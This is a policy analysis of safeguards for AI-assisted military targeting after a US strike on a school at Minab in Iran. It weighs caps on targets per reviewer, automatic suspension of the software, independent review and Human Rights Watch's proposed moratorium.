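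Independent investigators can help only if their findings reach the people who can fix the fault. Central Command held on to the Minab report, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. The Civilian Protection Center's remaining staff may not investigate the strike at all, officials told The Intercept. A rule sending such findings directly to the owners of the database and the software, with names and secrets removed if necessary, would let engineers start work before lawyers and commanders settle who is to blame.

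### Slowing down against an enemy that does not wait

A cap on targets per reviewer would have the clearest military disadvantage. If each target needs 45 minutes and each reviewer works a 12-hour shift, a reviewer could clear 16 targets a day, and a team of 20 could clear 320. Under this cap, preparing the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran would have taken 63 reviewers one day, or the team of 20 just over three days.

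Taking three days to prepare an attack on a fixed site has little downside, so a sensible cap would apply to planned attacks on fixed sites and leave urgent targets to the faster procedure. Commanders could abuse that exception by calling too many targets urgent, so somebody outside the command would need to count how often they used it.

The campaign's speed has also achieved less than its advocates hoped. By July, Admiral Cooper had told Washington that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. In November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Iran's continued attacks suggest that hitting low-priority buildings on the first day was worth less than the total of 1,000 implied. A slower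 start might still have been dangerous, since Iran might have fired more missiles in the first week.

Suspending software after a disaster would be a bigger step. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, borrows the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new versions once a service's failures exceed an agreed limit. He proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. The Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their safety or legality. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development, going beyond Directive 3000.09's focus on weapons, but it would not require an automatic pause.

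An automatic pause would give findings immediate consequences, but it could leave the cause unaddressed. If the Pentagon had suspended Maven after Minab, staff would have gone back to the same faulty database with slower tools. Commands that already tend to deny civilian deaths would have another reason to find an allegation not credible, and an enemy could invent atrocities to get a system switched off. A better version would let an outside body judge the evidence and suspend only the use that failed. At Minab, that use was strikes on fixed sites whose database entries nobody had updated.

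Human Rights Watch's moratorium would go furthest, by halting the use of AI as a basis for targeting decisions until armed forces met its conditions. It is the safest option if those conditions are unlikely to be met, and the evidence on review time gives some reason to think they are. But it would bind only the states that accepted it, and if governments drew it too broadly, it could rule out software that checks target lists for schools. A moratorium also would not have corrected the Minab entry. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform within the US military in March, when reports of the outdated data appeared, and much of the reform needed to protect the school was better upkeep of an old database.
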